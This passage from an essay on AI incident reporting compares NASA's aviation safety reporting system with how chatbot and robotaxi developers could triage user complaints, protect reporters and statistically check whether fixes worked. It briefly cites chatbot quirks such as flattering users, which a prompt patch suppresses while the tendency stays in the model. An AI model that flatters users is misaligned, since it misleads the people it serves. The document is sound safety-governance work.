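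Two analysts read each report within five working days. NASA (2021) says all of its analysts have at least ten years' experience in fields such as flying, air traffic control or maintenance. They combine reports about the same event and may phone the reporter with questions. In 2023 they received about 408 reports per working day, not far above the 330 complaints a day that a single employee once screened at NHTSA. NHTSA did not recognize the signs of GM's faulty ignition switches.

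Chatbot companies get too many thumbs-downs for two experts to read each one. A model could do the first sorting, provided that two people read everything it marks as serious and a random sample of what it sets aside. At least one of the two should work outside the team that built the release. For robotaxis, reports are fewer and the possible harm is greater, so people could read every report. Waymo's *Sharing our safety framework* (2020) describes a field safety program that collects, assesses and resolves concerns from employees, riders and the public.

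NASA has no power to correct the problems reported to it. This may help pilots trust it, but others have to act on its alerts. In 2023 it alerted Los Angeles International Airport to confusing markings near a runway. The airport replied that the area met the standards but agreed to enlarge a painted "X" and move it closer to the runway edge. A developer's triage team would need more power than NASA has, because a quirk can reach the whole fleet in days. Walcer and colleagues recommend a "Big Red Button", a simple action that undoes a risky change. The engineer on duty should be able to press it without asking the people who launched the release, and without fear of punishment if the alarm is false.

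Protection matters most for people who report their own mistakes. The FAA generally waives the penalty for a pilot who unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it to NASA within ten days. The waiver doesn't cover crimes or accidents, or pilots with another violation in the previous five years. A robotaxi company could offer similar protection to remote staff. A staff member who gives a car a wrong answer may be the only person who knows that the camera view was confusing. They have little reason to mention it if the likely result is a reprimand.

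Confidentiality is harder to copy, because a developer needs the account or trip number to find the right log. NASA removes names only after its analysts have asked their questions, and a developer could similarly remove identifying details once it has found the log. Only 3 of the 12 systems in Longpre and colleagues' survey let people report anonymously.

NASA sends each reporter a receipt and publishes lessons from the reports in a monthly newsletter. An AI developer should at least acknowledge a report from a chatbot user or a school district, and later tell them whether it found and fixed the problem, could not reproduce it, or has not looked yet. In September 2025, Anthropic posted dated updates while it investigated complaints about Claude, announced that it had found the causes, and delivered the technical explanation it had promised for the following week. In spring 2026, by contrast,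 users complained of feeling "gaslit" by Anthropic's response, and several of Claude Code's heaviest users said they had canceled their subscriptions, according to Fortune (2026).

### False alarms, campaigns and inconvenient reports

Most weak reports will not turn out to describe real quirks. In the worked example, 100 reports, each with a 5% chance of being real, would include about five real quirks. The log search would find similar cases for four of them, and for nine or ten of the other 95 reports, so fewer than a third of the reports sent to full investigation would be real. A triage team that expects this is less likely to lose patience. The search would also miss one real quirk, so the developer should keep the reports without matches on file and reopen one if a similar report comes in.

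The team can handle organized campaigns similarly, by grouping identical messages under one ticket, checking the specific claim and telling the organizers what it found. Longpre and colleagues learned that people who receive reports also want to know whether the reporter has gone public or is about to, because that affects how urgently they must respond. Only two of the forms included this question. Publicity is a good reason to answer sooner, but it doesn't make the behavior more harmful, so a viral joke shouldn't move ahead of an unpublicized report of an injury.

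Developers also have reasons to dismiss complaints that are correct. The people who understand a release best are often those who built it, and a confirmed fault can mean a recall, refunds or a delayed launch. Normal variation is an easy excuse. Anthropic says it had trouble at first distinguishing the 2026 complaints from normal variation in user feedback. This was probably true, but a company that wanted to ignore the complaints could have said the same.

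As a safeguard, the developer can require a written reason for closing any serious report and have someone outside the product team recheck a random sample of closed reports. If an auditor rechecks 100 of 10,000 closed reports and finds no real quirks, then by the rule of three, up to 3% of the closed reports, or 300, could still describe one.

### Did the fix work?

Suppose that a quirk has caused 1.5 events a week, as in Austin's school bus cases, and the two weeks after a fix are quiet. If nothing had changed, the developer would expect three events in that time. The chance of seeing none is:

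e^(−1.5 × 2) = e^(−3) ≈ 5%

Two quiet weeks are encouraging, but they would sometimes happen even if the fix did nothing. They also provide little evidence of how much the fix helped. The formula that adds one event gives a new rate of 0.5 a week, and the rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.5, the same as the old rate. The developer would need about 20 quiet weeks to show that the rate had fallen by at least 90%.

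The calculation assumes that exposure stayed the same. If schools closed for one of the two weeks, the chance of seeing no events with an unchanged policy would rise to 22%. A growing fleet can instead make a successful fix look like a failure. If exposure doubles and the count stays at 1.5 a week, the rate per encounter has halved. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) examines a robotaxi record with at most four incidents a month and none in 57% of months, over a period when deployment grew about a hundredfold. Changes in exposure affected that record more than changes in the safety of each vehicle did.

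Timing can make a useless fix look good, because developers tend to release fixes after a bad spell. At a steady 1.5 events a week, about 8% of two-week periods will have six or more events by chance. The two weeks after such a period will average three events, so the count will usually fall by half or more even if the fix does nothing. But news of the fix may prompt a new surge of reports, so the developer should judge the fix mainly by the events in its logs.

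A developer can learn faster whether a fix worked by tracking milder events that happen more often. Suppose that 30 times a week, a robotaxi starts to pull away from a stopped bus and then brakes. A drop to 15 in the first week after a fix would be very unlikely to happen by chance. The developer can also compare fixed and unfixed cars during the rollout, but it shouldn't prolong the rollout of a safety fix just to get a better comparison.

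A fix can work but appear to fail if something else causes the same symptom. Suppose one fault causes an average of one event a week and an unrelated fault causes one every two weeks. Completely fixing the first would still leave the second, and the next report would look like evidence that the fix had failed. The developer needs to check whether the same fault caused the new event, as well as whether the outcome was the same. In Austin, for example, a car passed a bus after a remote agent gave a wrong answer, which shows little about whether the November software update worked.

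Replaying old cases can test the mechanism directly. The developer should run the old policy first and confirm that it fails in the replay. If the old policy passes, the replay has left out something important, and a pass by the new policy is weak evidence of improvement.

### Patching the prompt or removing the cause

A chatbot developer can often suppress a quirk within hours by changing the system prompt, as OpenAI did with flattery and goblins. The tendency remains in the model, though, and removing its cause may require another round of training, which can take months. For a serious quirk, a developer will usually need to do both.

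A prompt patch can also cause new problems, as Anthropic's word limit for Claude Code did. Anthropic now says it will run a broad set of tests on every change to Claude Code's system prompt. For any change that might make the model less capable, it will also add a waiting period and a gradual rollout. An emergency patch can't wait that long, so the developer should run the full tests while the patch is in use.

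CISA similarly distinguishes a workaround, which prevents attackers from using a weakness, from a fix, which removes it. In its system, the existence of either one doesn't lower the priority of the weakness. A developer could likewise keep the ticket open after a prompt patch until it has dealt with the cause. Engineers should test the retrained model without the patch, because an instruction that suppresses the quirk would also hide a failed attempt to remove it.
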